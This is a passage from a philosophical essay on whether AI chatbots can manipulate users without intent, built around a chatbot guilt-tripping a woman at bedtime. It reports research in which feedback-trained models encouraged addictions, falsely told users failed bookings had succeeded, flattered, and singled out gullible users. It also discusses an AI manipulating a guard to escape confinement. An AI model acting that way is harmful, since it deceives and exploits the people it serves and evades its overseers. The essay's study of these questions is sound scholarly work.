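
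| Reply | Extra minutes tonight | Extra minutes on the next five evenings | Total over six evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tip | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Guilt line | 3 | 20 | 23 |

Training favours the tip by 5 to 3 if the developer scores each evening separately, but it favours the guilt line by 23 to 5 if the developer adds up all six evenings. Adding up just two evenings would favour the guilt line by 7 to 5. Developers often give later rewards less weight, but even if each of the six evenings counted half as much as the one before, the guilt line would still score higher, by about 6.9 to 5.

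The developer can describe its aim in both cases as "more minutes of use". An investigator who reads only that phrase in the company's documents cannot tell which reply the training favoured. The engineer who set the horizon may not have been thinking about guilt. According to Carroll and colleagues, platforms first became interested in long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, which gets the next click but disappoints people afterwards.

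Training with a short horizon can still reward guilt trips. On an evening when the chatbot has no tip to offer, the guilt line gains 3 minutes, while a plain good night gains none. The diagram also contains a path through the user's guilt whichever horizon the developer chooses. If the two effects added up, a chatbot that could both give the tip and make her feel guilty would gain 8 minutes tonight instead of 5, so there is an incentive to control her guilt even in one-evening training, although the tip adds more time. Calling the guilt line "incentivised" therefore means comparing it with some alternative over some period, and a finding that doesn't specify both is hard to check.

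The company may also bring back the long horizon without noticing. Carroll and colleagues point out that firms train systems repeatedly and adjust their settings, and that this outer process can favour long-term strategies even if each round of training uses only short-term results. If the company in the example trains on single evenings but releases whichever version has the best monthly figures, it may select the version with the guilt line. An investigator should therefore ask how the company chooses between versions as well as how it scores replies.

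### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a language model on its users' ratings. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

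The experiments used four settings. In the first, people talked to the model as if to a therapist about habits such as drinking or gambling, and rated it highly if it supported them. It learned to encourage the habits. When a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for more cards, the trained model called the plan clever. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In the third, users asked for advice about trying something risky, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users asked about politics, and it learned to agree with them, however extreme their views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned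 harmful behaviour.

The researchers then made only some of the simulated therapy users easy to exploit. The model saw a short description of each user, and the exploitable ones came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users' bad habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. This still happened when no user was described as gullible.

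This is close to a laboratory version of B, because the researchers rewarded approval and did not tell the model how to get it. The behaviour also looks less like a reflex because the model replied differently to the same request for help depending on whether encouragement would earn a good rating from that user. This is roughly what Carroll and colleagues mean by acting as if in pursuit of an incentive, though the model could also have learned a simple rule linking certain descriptions to certain replies.

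Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training material, but it did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead nudged people away from making them, which is harder to detect. This switch came from the training process, which kept whatever earned good ratings and got past the filter, whereas in a person it would suggest a goal and a search for another way to reach it.

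Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a plainly harmful motive. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and doubt that it reflects how the model arrived at its replies. The ratings would have predicted those replies better than the model's stated reasons. So in version D, a kinder sentence in the log would not have cleared the chatbot of manipulation.

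The main limitation is that no real people took part, since repeatedly training models on them would have been costly and possibly unethical. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic. The experiments don't confirm that longer horizons increase harm. Training over as many as ten steps did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two, but it was so unstable that this is weak evidence either way.

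### When the model cannot tell users apart

In those experiments, the model could identify which users were easy to exploit. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when it can't. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to be an empathetic listener, using the emotional reactions of simulated users as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame. Other forum members had already given a verdict on these posts.

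Before training, the model cleared about 34% of the people whom the forum had found at fault. After training, this figure hardly changed if none of the simulated users wanted validation, but it rose by three to four points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share who did. The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who were not, but it had become more likely to clear both. Explicitly asking to be told if they were wrong gave people almost no protection. Across the runs in which a quarter or a half of the simulated users wanted validation, the share of at-fault people cleared rose by 11 points among those who asked for honesty and by 13 among those who made no request.

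When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, it behaved much as it had in the earlier study. It cleared at least 96% of the users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with everyone else.

These results make it harder to read a purpose from an objective. Every run used the same reward and differed only in its mix of users, yet only some runs produced a more flattering model. The effect also persisted when the researchers replaced the emotional reactions with another model's rating of the whole conversation. Nothing in the rating instructions mentioned agreement or rewarded flattery, but the rating model could see the users' reactions, and these led it to reward flattery. Carroll and colleagues had already warned that one has to examine the entire training setup and not just the objective, and here the setup included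 the users.

The benefit clause is also unclear about whether it concerns the individual user's response or the reward across all users. Suppose a man who was in the wrong asks for an honest opinion, and the model tells him he did nothing wrong. Flattery raised the reward overall in training, but someone like him might well have rewarded a frank answer just as highly. His case may count as an error if the clause concerns his own response, but as manipulation if it concerns the kind of reply that raised the reward overall. The second reading is more sensible, because training works on averages and the model had no way of knowing which kind of user he was. But it means that the purpose we read from the objective may have nothing to do with the person who complains.

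Other recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond these experiments. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a 2026 conference paper, explains theoretically how flawed human feedback can lead a model to put agreement before accuracy. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve their users' well-being, observes that affirming replies tend to score well in short-term evaluations. Researchers also continue to develop engagement-based objectives. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a recommender learns from the engagement that a model of the user predicts.

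### A score is not a goal

The most obvious objection is that a trained system may not pursue what its training rewarded. The CoinRun program was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to run to the right. Developers who inferred its purpose from the reward would have mispredicted its later behavior.

Kenton and colleagues foresee this and suggest using the objective that best explains how the system behaves in unfamiliar situations, rather than the one used in training. Tarsney thinks the training objective is too narrow a guide, and that inferring an objective from behaviour brings back most of the difficulty of deciding what an AI system prefers. He makes the same complaint about "as if" intent. A system might consistently push people in one direction even though its behaviour as a whole fits no coherent set of incentives.

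There is a good answer to the part of this objection that concerns the training objective. Someone who reads a purpose from the objective can be claiming only that the reproach is common because it lengthened conversations in the past, not that the system now pursues that purpose. This can be true even if the model reproaches people by reflex, just as a hoverfly does nothing to keep up its disguise. Tarsney's complaint about "as if" intent is harder to answer. Behavioural tests can show whether a reproach depends on its results, but an investigator learns little from a system that passes some of them and fails others.

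The historical answer, however, would give companies an easy way to escape the charge of manipulation. Suppose a second company trains a chatbot to imitate transcripts from the chatbot in version B. The copy reproaches its users in the same words and just as often, but nobody ever rewarded it for keeping them talking. If only the reward matters, the first chatbot manipulates people and the second merely repeats its training data, which is hard to accept. One can reply that the reproach was in the transcripts only because it kept people talking, so it has the same purpose in the copy.

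But this reply also affects version C, in which the model learned the reproach from human writing. People reproach departing friends partly because it sometimes makes them stay. If a purpose can pass from one chatbot to another through transcripts, it is not obvious why it can't pass from people to a chatbot through novels and messages. The transcripts come from a process that selected for a single result, though, whereas people write sulky goodbyes for many reasons, including to portray a sulky character. That makes the inherited purpose in version C weaker and more mixed, but doesn't remove it.

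Without such inheritance, version C falls outside Kenton and colleagues' definition. Pre-training does have an objective, predicting text, and the reproach may have lowered the loss because sulky goodbyes occur in that text. But the loss depends only on how well the model predicts existing writing. Neither the woman's guilt nor her twenty minutes affect it, so a causal influence diagram would show no path from the reply through her feelings to the loss. By this definition the chatbot made an error, though the term fits poorly because the reply accurately copies how people talk.

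Version A is also a problem for the definition, even though it is the clearest case. If the developer trained the model only to follow instructions, the woman's staying benefits the deployer and not the system, so the benefit clause may exclude it. That matters little in practice, because the deployer's intention is on record. In version D, whether the definition applies depends entirely on how the developer trained the model, which the story does not reveal.

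In version B, the training objective is a better substitute for an intention on some accounts of manipulation than on others. The score counts a guilty minute the same as a happy one. This resembles the manipulator that Baron and Klenk describe, who wants an effect and does not care how it comes about. It doesn't resemble Noggle's 1996 manipulator, who aims to move someone away from the emotions she ought to have, because cheerful good company would have been rewarded just as much if it had kept people longer. The training code therefore doesn't contain the intention to lead astray that some accounts require.

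An investigator with access to the developer's systems could adapt Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison to test whether the reward explains the reproach. She would repeat the training with simulated users whose guilt does not affect how long they stay. The reproach should become rare in version B but remain in version C.

Real chatbots often have a mixed history, because developers start with a model trained on a great deal of human writing and then reward some of what it does. An easier check is to compare the model before and after the reward training. Suppose it reproached users at 3% of goodbyes before and 40% after. If the training only added reproaches and replaced none, about 37 of every 40 reproaches after training are due to the reward, though the one the woman received could still be among the other three.

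## Judging by whether reason was bypassed and why the behaviour occurs

A training record can explain why a chatbot reproaches its users, but not what is wrong with a reproach. Some philosophers define manipulation by what an influence does to a person's thinking, whatever the influencer's state of mind. On such an intent-free account, the chatbot may have manipulated the woman in the goodnight case even if nobody wanted her to feel guilty. But these accounts can easily be too broad, because many things disturb people's thinking without manipulating them.

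### Falling short of an ideal

Anne Barnhill reached a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent by revising Noggle's, in which a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideal settings. In a 2012 workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill tests the idea on pairs of similar cases. In one case, Janice has booked a trip to Brazil. Her father Mike thinks she should save her money, so he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the other, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike keeps telling her that this was wrong until she feels so guilty that she returns it. Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation, because guilt is a fitting response to embezzlement but not to booking a holiday.

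In another pair of cases, a homeowner bakes cookies before showing the house to buyers, and a bakery puts a fresh batch in an open window. The smell works on people in much the same way in both, but for Barnhill only the homeowner manipulates anyone, because the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house.

Barnhill then narrows the definition. The influence must act directly on someone's psychology, so Mike would not be manipulating Janice if he secretly drugged her to make her agreeable. Lies and plain intimidation don't count either, though Barnhill admits that excluding them may look ad hoc. Finally, the person must fall short of the ideal in a way that typically goes against her self-interest, or probably does so in the circumstances. Barnhill adds this condition because of cases like the adviser who persuades a president to invade a country by pointing out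 that it will help him get re-elected. The president is being far too selfish, but the adviser does not seem to have manipulated him.

The 2012 draft still required the manipulator to act intentionally and used the manipulator's own ideals as the standard. Barnhill's published chapter, "What Is Manipulation?" (2014), drops the word "intentionally" from the definition. It also changes the example of Mike and Janice. In the later version, which Klenk quotes, Janice is going to New York, and Mike sincerely thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. Barnhill still treats this as a manipulative guilt trip, whereas under Noggle's 1996 definition Mike's sincerity would mean he was not manipulating Janice.

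The woman in the goodnight case has done nothing to feel guilty about, and giving in to misplaced guilt is not usually good for anyone. Barnhill's published definition therefore covers all four versions of the case, which differ only in where the chatbot's words came from.

Allen Wood, writing in the same 2014 volume, describes manipulation as influence that circumvents or subverts a person's rational decision-making. For example, a catchy jingle might circumvent it by making a brand feel familiar, and flattery might subvert it by making a weak argument look strong. Wood also accepts that there can be manipulation without a manipulator, so the influence need not have a mind behind it. He thinks much manipulative advertising deceives nobody, and Klenk quotes him as finding this "more appalling than reassuring".

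### Mud and a familiar face

Suppose Jane glances at a streak of mud, mistakes it for something dangerous, and hurries home in fear. She has not deliberated, her fear is misplaced, and she misses a pleasant walk. The mud has circumvented her rational decision-making and made her fall short of an ideal for emotion, but it would be absurd to say it manipulated her. Barnhill's requirement that the influence be direct does not obviously exclude this case, since the sight of the mud affects Jane's fear about as directly as Mike's words affect Janice's guilt.

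Requiring a manipulator to be an agent would rule out the mud, but not the stranger in an example from Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*. Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship in which he and his partner drank heavily. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he feels a strong desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants in a way that bypasses his reasoning and is bad for him, but has not manipulated him.

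Requiring intent again would exclude both the mud and the stranger, but it would also exclude an algorithm that has learned, without its designers' knowledge, to keep people watching by upsetting them. An intent-free definition therefore needs another way to distinguish such an algorithm from the stranger at dinner.

### Asking why the behaviour is there

In "Manipulative Machines" (2022), Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson propose that the difference lies in why the behaviour occurs. As Cardiff University's post explains, they count a behaviour or feature as manipulation only if it meets two conditions:

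1. It tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
2. It is there partly because it tends to have this kind of influence.

The second condition, the explanatory one, is that the influence must help explain whatever causes it. The mud that frightened Jane is there because of rain and somebody's boots, and would be there even if it frightened nobody. Daniel's reaction to the stranger's face does not explain why the face looks as it does. The influence is real in both cases, but neither meets the condition.

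A small change to Daniel's story reverses the result. Suppose he uses an app that sells drinks, and its software tries different photographs in his advertisements. He orders most often when the model resembles his former partner, so the software shows him more faces like that one. Nobody at the company knows about the partner, but the software shows him these faces because of their effect on him, so the explanatory condition is met.

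Ordinary advertising can be manipulative on this account without any bad intention. A beer advertisement might show friends laughing on a beach but give no information about the beer. If the company keeps running it because it makes people want the beer without giving them a reason to, it meets both conditions, even if the copywriter sincerely believes that beer makes people happy. Noggle's reply about the sincere advertiser would clear the copywriter but not the advertisement. A poster announcing a lower price may also stay up because it sells beer, but it does not meet the first condition because it works by telling people something they have reason to care about.

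The Cardiff post's main example is an imaginary Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After training, it shows people in the United States far-right videos urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer did not expect this, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they tend to keep people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen to. The post concludes that the algorithm itself manipulates people, and that companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing such systems.

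An AI system that talks its way out of confinement can meet the conditions in more than one way. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) discusses the film *Ex Machina*, in which the android Ava pretends to love an engineer, Caleb, so that he will help her escape, then leaves him to die. If Ava has a plan, she shows affection because of what affection does to people like Caleb. Now suppose that a system without anything like a plan practised thousands of appeals on simulated guards, and training kept a declaration of love because it worked. The declaration would still occur because of its effect on guards. If the system instead convinced its guard with sound evidence that the confinement served no purpose, it would have persuaded him rather than manipulated him. And if it had copied a declaration of love from a science-fiction story, with no history of such declarations working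 on anyone, it would probably fail the explanatory condition even if the guard opened the door.

An intention can therefore meet the explanatory condition, but so can trial and error or training. This means the account covers version A of the goodnight case, which was a problem for Kenton and colleagues' definition. The deployer wrote the instruction because guilt keeps people in conversations, and it does not matter whether the model benefited from the woman's staying.

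Bypassing reason can be part of why the algorithm shows certain videos, even though its score measures only minutes of watching. One could argue that the algorithm shows them because people watch them, and that the bypassing is incidental. But if the videos hold people only by provoking reactions that override their judgement, then without those reactions there would have been no extra minutes to reward. The bypassing would not be part of the explanation if the same videos held people equally well by informing them.

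### A function in place of an intention

Klenk's indifference view also does without intention. On this view, influence is manipulation when it is directed at a goal and the method was not chosen to reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk presents this as a shift of attention from what manipulators intend to what they fail to do or intend. However, Klenk's 2021 article *(Online) Manipulation* still defined the manipulator in terms of aims.

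In the same article, Klenk suggests applying the definition to technology by asking, for example, whether the designers of Headspace, a meditation app, would have chosen its "Mindful Moments" notifications if the messages had not shown users any reason to be mindful. By Klenk's definition, the messages are manipulative if the designers chose them to increase use of the app and would have sent them anyway. But the test still depends on what the designers would have done, which is hard to establish when software chooses the messages.

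By 2024, Klenk was suggesting that the view could be understood in terms of the function of a means of influence, without reference to intentions. For instance, a streaming site's "watch next" button may have the function of getting people to watch another video. The button is manipulative if that function doesn't include showing them a reason to watch. Klenk's blog post applies this to subscriptions that are tedious to cancel. The tedium's function is to keep customers, which explains the design, and it can have this function even if no individual, company or device intended the result.

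Klenk originally called this feature "carelessness", but that suggested laziness, and many manipulators choose their methods with great care. "Indifference" means only that they do not care whether the method shows the other person a reason. A swindler may spend a week choosing the right words and still be indifferent in this sense.

The indifference view and the explanatory condition lead to the same conclusion about the Instagram algorithm, but to different conclusions about Klenk's politician, who uses sound arguments only to win votes. Klenk counts this as manipulation, but it does not meet the first condition set by Pepp and her co-authors, because the arguments work through the voters' reason. Someone deciding whether a user has a complaint would do better to require that the influence bypassed the user's reason.

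The indifference view explains why manipulation can look pleasant. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman in a café confiding in an old friend, who listens patiently and reminds her of her worth when she doubts herself. He was oddly forgetful and shallow for a while, but that "has since been fixed", which suggests he is software. His patience might help her think clearly about her life, or it might be there only because patient replies keep people subscribed. A transcript might look the same in both cases.

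Klenk therefore doubts that one can detect manipulation from the text alone. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. Similarly, if a health assistant tells a user to be ashamed of what she ordered for dinner, the message alone may not show whether it is manipulative. A safety team can use software that flags guilt-inducing phrases to choose which transcripts to read, but the team would still need to know why the system produces those phrases.

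### Whether purpose has come back under another name

One objection is that both accounts remove intention from the definition and then reintroduce it as an "explanation" or a "function". Klenk says that influence must be directed at a goal, and accidental influence doesn't count. If only minds can have goals, this condition still requires intention.

This is partly true, because both accounts require something like a purpose. But that purpose can come from the history of a behaviour instead of from a mental state, as with the hoverfly's stripes.

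Klenk's version is less clear on this point than the explanatory condition, because Klenk allows an artefact's goals to come from several sources, including its use plan (roughly, how designers or users mean it to be used) and its affordances (the actions it makes possible). In version B, no plan for the chatbot included making people feel guilty, so the reproach has no function if functions come from plans. If functions come from affordances, almost everything a chatbot writes could have the function of influencing someone. The view works best for version B if the function of a reproach depends on why training kept it. On that reading, Klenk's first element comes close to the explanatory condition.

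A defender of intent might reply that a historical purpose is a poor substitute for intent because it gives the victim nobody to blame. The algorithm can't be blamed, since it cannot regret what it did. But the company may still be to blame for not checking what its training would produce, whether or not the algorithm has a mind.

### How much of the explanation is enough

Pepp and her co-authors require only that a behaviour be there "partly" because of its influence, and small contributions of this kind are easy to find. The stranger at Daniel's dinner may have chosen a flattering shirt because it tends to attract people, and attraction often bypasses judgement. The natural way to avoid counting the stranger as a manipulator is to require that the explanation involve the influence at issue. The shirt is there because it attracts people, not because it makes recovering alcoholics want a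 drink.

Even with that restriction, the effect's contribution to the behaviour can be large or small. Suppose a chatbot reproaches its users at 40% of goodbyes. If reproaches had not lengthened conversations in training, the figure might have been 3% or 36%. The effect explains most of the behaviour in the first case but very little in the second, and a definition that treats the two alike will classify a lot of harmless behaviour as manipulation. It seems better to ask how much rarer the behaviour would have been without its effect than to look for a single cutoff. A developer could estimate the real figures with the retraining experiment described in the last section.

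Comparing the model before and after training is easier, but it can miss the effect altogether. Suppose a model has learned from human writing to reproach its users at 40% of goodbyes. The developer then trains it for length of use while penalising unnecessary remarks, and the figure stays at 40%, so the training appears to have had no effect on the reproach. But if the developer repeats the training with simulated users who don't respond to guilt, the figure might fall to 5%, because the penalty would remove a remark that gained nothing. In that case, the original training did not create the habit, but the reproach survived it because it kept people talking. That is enough for the explanatory condition, just as it would be if a landlord inherited a faulty meter and kept it because it overcharged his tenants.

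The explanatory condition seems to concern habits, so it is better suited to judging whether an app's general way of saying goodbye is manipulative than whether a particular goodbye is.

### Trust and rules of thumb

Wood's account and Pepp and her co-authors' account both depend on what it means to bypass reason. Klenk argues that if it means bypassing conscious deliberation, much innocent influence does so. People usually accept what a trustworthy source tells them without working through the evidence. They also rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that a thing they recognise is larger or better than one they don't, which is sensible when the things they recognise do tend to be larger or better. Klenk adds that some manipulation, including charm and peer pressure, doesn't seem to bypass reason.

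The explanatory condition does not solve this problem. A hospital puts a radiation warning on a door because people obey such signs without much deliberation. If bypassing reason meant only bypassing deliberation, the sign would meet both conditions and the hospital would be manipulating its visitors.

Barnhill's ideals offer a better way to understand bypassing. A visitor who trusts a hospital's warning sign doesn't fall short of any ideal for belief, even if she isn't thinking about it. Hospitals seldom put up such signs without good reason, and she would stop trusting them if they did, so her trust is a reasonable response to evidence. The same goes for someone who buys a cookie because it smells good. On this view, an influence, however quickly it works, bypasses reason only if it gets a person to believe, want or feel something that she would have no adequate reason to.

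This also explains what is wrong with the chatbot's reproach. Feeling a little guilty when a friend sounds hurt is usually reasonable, because people who sound hurt often are, and one may have been thoughtless. The reaction is much less reliable with a chatbot whose hurt tone comes from a reward or a copied phrase. Barnhill calls this kind of disposition a contextual weakness, one that normally serves a person well but becomes a liability in a particular setting. The reproach can therefore mislead the woman even if she is not unusually gullible or lonely.

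The drawback is that someone has to decide which responses fall short of the ideal. Barnhill notes that people often disagree about whether a sad film is manipulative because they disagree about how sad its story ought to make them. People can fairly easily agree that a user owes a chatbot no apology for going to bed. They would have more trouble agreeing about a user who had promised to come back and help it finish a story, or one who has talked to the same companion every night for three years and believes that it depends on her.

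### People who sincerely say whatever works

If manipulation doesn't require intent, sincere people can be manipulators. For example, a preacher's voice might tremble by accident one Sunday, and the collection might be larger than usual. Over the years the tremble becomes part of his style, though he never notices why. He believes every word he says. If the tremble makes people give more than they would on reflection, and that effect is part of why he still does it, he meets the explanatory condition. He probably also meets Klenk's condition if the tremble functions to raise money and does nothing to show people why they should give.

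Klenk accepts results like this. Parents who want young children to do something often choose whatever method works, because the children can't yet grasp the reasons. Klenk counts these parents as manipulators under the 2021 definition, even though they care about their children's reasons, because they do not choose their methods to reveal those reasons. Officials who rearrange people's options to steer them towards better choices count too, as do many sellers. Klenk replies that calling something "manipulation" should not in itself condemn it, and that much manipulation, perhaps including that of parents, is permissible.

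This reply avoids accusing parents of wrongdoing, but it makes the word "manipulative" less useful to a regulator. Finding a company's app manipulative would then count no more against the company than the same finding would count against a mother who makes a game of brushing teeth. The preacher's case suggests a different answer, to judge the practice separately from the person. His congregation can reasonably want the trembling to stop, though he may deserve no blame until someone explains its effect to him.

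Klenk also acknowledges a danger that every generative AI system will turn out to be manipulative. In 2021, Klenk suspected that machines might be unable to aim at revealing reasons because most could not even understand causes. If that were right, a chatbot that correctly explained why a bridge was unsafe would manipulate its listeners.

The functional reading avoids this problem, since a method can have the function of revealing reasons without the system understanding what a reason is. A developer might reward an AI mathematics tutor only when pupils can later solve new problems without help. Training would then favour explanations because they help pupils see why an answer is right. The tutor would have no more intentions than the companion chatbot, but it would behave as it does for a different reason.

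Klenk tentatively suggests checking for indifference by comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A discrepancy might indicate manipulation. The comparison is hard to use because many innocent remarks would also differ. "Sleep well" gives the woman no reason to do anything, and a chatbot designed purely to reveal reasons might never write it. The discrepancy matters only if the remark also has the function of influencing her.

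Both accounts are open to dispute. Cohen (2025) maintains in the chapter *An Elusive Concept* that philosophy lacks a broad theory that settles both what manipulation means and when it is wrong.

### Being manipulated without a manipulator

In a 2022 chapter, Klenk separates the question of whether someone was manipulated from the question of who or what acted manipulatively. On this account, someone's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. Klenk's example is Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has led him to believe she is unfaithful. Othello's belief would have been just as much the product of manipulation if Iago had been an android. The same would be true even if Desdemona really had been unfaithful, because the problem is how Othello came to hold the belief.

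This fits the idea that the woman's evening was the same in every version. The chatbot's claim that it had saved up so much to tell her was presumably false, and she may have been entitled not to be misled, whatever produced the claim. If so, she could have been manipulated even in version C. But much depends on what "in the relevant sense" means. A woman who walks to work because a thief took her bicycle also acts as she does because of an injustice, but nobody has manipulated her. It is also unclear whether a false remark that nobody chose is an injustice or only a misfortune, unless the company had a duty to prevent it.

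### The reproach that training kept and the reproach from novels

Version B meets both conditions set by Pepp and her co-authors. The reproach made users feel guilty without good reason, and training kept it because guilty users stayed longer. Version B is also manipulative on the indifference view if functions come from training, since the reproach then has the function of lengthening conversations, and nothing in the training favoured replies that showed users a reason to stay. In 2024, Klenk thought generative systems would likely be trained to influence people in the future, and Williams and colleagues have since produced similar systems in laboratory experiments with user ratings. Someone who accepts either account can therefore call version B manipulation without deciding whether the developer was reckless or the chatbot has a mind.

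Version C is harder to judge. The reproach disturbs the woman's thinking just as much, so the first condition is met. But the model produces it because such reproaches are common in human writing, and would do so even if they had no effect on any user. The reproach may inherit a purpose from the people who wrote such reproaches, a possibility raised in the last section.

The explanatory condition gives a reason to resist that idea. A thumbscrew in a museum exists because it was good at hurting people, but the museum does not display it for that reason. Similarly, reproaches may have entered human speech because they make people stay, while the model repeats them only because they are common. On its most plausible reading, the condition concerns why the chatbot says this to users now. In version C, the effect of the reproaches on users is at most a remote part of that explanation, so on this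 reading the chatbot does not manipulate her.

On the indifference view, the reproach in version C could count as manipulative or not. Klenk thinks the view suits systems that critics call "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that reproduce patterns in language without regard to truth. The model in version C is certainly indifferent to whether the woman has a reason to stay. But Klenk also excludes purely accidental influence, and it is not clear that the reproach has the function of influencing her. One could say that the whole app has the function of keeping people engaged, and that everything the chatbot writes shares it, but that would make "Sleep well" manipulative too. If each habit of speech needs its own function, the reproach has none, and Klenk's view, like the explanatory condition, implies that it is not manipulative.

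This result may not last, because companies choose between models. The deployer might test the model from version C against a politer one and keep it because its users stay longer, without knowing that guilt is the reason. The model would still say goodbye in the same words, but those words would now reach users partly because they make people feel guilty enough to stay. The app would then meet the explanatory condition much as it does in version B.

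## Judging by the effect on beliefs and choices

Under the explanatory condition, whether the reproach in version C is manipulation can depend on why the deployer keeps the model. Someone who cares mainly about what happens to users may doubt that the deployer's reasons should matter. Tarsney proposes judging AI-generated statements by the beliefs and choices they tend to lead readers to, regardless of what produced them, so on his account the deployer's reasons make no difference.

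### The choice she would endorse

Tarsney treats an AI system's statement as manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Under these conditions, she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think, given the choice's difficulty. A "statement" can be anything from one sentence to a long essay.

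Suppose a man is about to buy a printer for £60. An AI shopping assistant praises a £40 model, and he buys that one instead. Many reviewers have pointed out that its ink costs three times as much. If he had read their reviews and thought about it for half an hour, he would have considered the cheaper printer the worse choice for him. Judged by its effect, the assistant's praise was manipulative, regardless of why the assistant didn't mention the cost of the ink.

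Philosophers often imagine an ideal adviser who knows every relevant fact and reasons perfectly. Tarsney's conditions are only "semi-ideal" because the person sees only public information, has limited time, and may reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions. The advantage is that researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and ask them what they think. Nobody can observe what a perfectly rational version of someone would choose, so developers or regulators would have to guess, and their guesses would probably be close to their own opinions.

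The standard is what a better-informed version of the person would endorse for her as she actually is, which may differ from what that version would do herself. For example, a woman who already knew the result of a medical test would have no reason to take it, but she could still want her uninformed self to take it.

Tarsney avoids defining manipulation as leading people away from what is in fact good for them. Under that definition, a chatbot that hid evidence of a vaccine's side effects to get people vaccinated would not be manipulating them if vaccination was good for them. Tarsney does not want AI systems to steer people this way, because developers or regulators would have to decide what is good.

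In the goodnight case, the woman would have gone to bed if the chatbot had not reproached her. If she had first read about how companion chatbots work and thought about it for a few minutes, she would probably have concluded that the chatbot had not saved up anything to tell her, and that staying up out of guilt was worse than going to sleep. If so, the reproach is manipulative in all four versions. In version A, she might still not have known about the deployer's instruction, since public information need not include a secret system prompt, but the verdict does not depend on her knowing about it.

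A sad film might also keep her up longer than she would endorse. Tarsney can avoid calling the film manipulative because the definition is part of a proposal to hold AI-generated content to a stricter standard than content from people. We tolerate a car advertisement that mentions the car's safety award and omits a rival's more credible one, partly because we have learned to discount such claims. People are also similar enough in ability that mild deception gives nobody a great advantage. Both protections are less reliable against a system that can write a different message for each of a million people, or that its users trust as blindly as Tarsney admits to trusting navigation apps. This justifies a special rule for AI systems, but it doesn't show that the rule captures what people ordinarily mean by manipulation.

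### Leaving out minds and secrecy

Tarsney leaves out mental states for three reasons. The practical one is that a persuasive system can be dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Philosophers are also likely to keep disagreeing about whether AI systems have mental states. Even if they agreed, it would be hard to tell what a particular system intends, because we cannot rely on the introspection and long experience that help us understand other people.

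More investigation may not settle whether an AI system has intentions, because much of the dispute is about which theory of intention is correct. A regulator who knew the correct theory still would not know from it how many people a chatbot will mislead. Tarsney allows that knowing a system's intentions could help predict this, since a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of situations. Intentions might also matter for whether the system is to blame.

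Tarsney does not require manipulation to be covert, because people can know that an advertisement or a political message is trying to manipulate them and still be affected by it. The woman may recognise the reproach as a guilt trip and stay up anyway. Susser and colleagues would say that a blatant guilt trip is not manipulation, but for Tarsney it can be.

Secrecy may still affect how well manipulation works. In the experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people talked with an AI agent that was trying to change their beliefs, and some saw notes during the conversation that disclosed its manipulative tactics. On a scale of 0 to 100, the beliefs of those who saw the notes moved an average of 3.3 points in the agent's direction, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't. This result supports Tarsney's suggestion that a separate AI system add context to AI-generated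 statements. The result does not show that the people who saw the notes ended up with better beliefs, since a warning about tactics could also lead someone to dismiss a good argument.

### Being pushed too far

Tarsney similarly defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs about a question further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.

Suppose a man is considering buying a used car. His credence that its gearbox will fail within a year is 0.4, but it would be 0.6 if he had read other owners' reports and thought about them. He therefore starts 0.2 below the credence he would endorse. The table shows what happens if a chatbot's statement changes his credence.

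| New credence | Distance from 0.6 | Has the statement misled him? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |

The push to 0.9 moves him in the right direction, but so far that he ends up further away than he began. The push to 0.75 also goes too far, but it leaves him closer than before. These results are the same whether or not the gearbox later fails.

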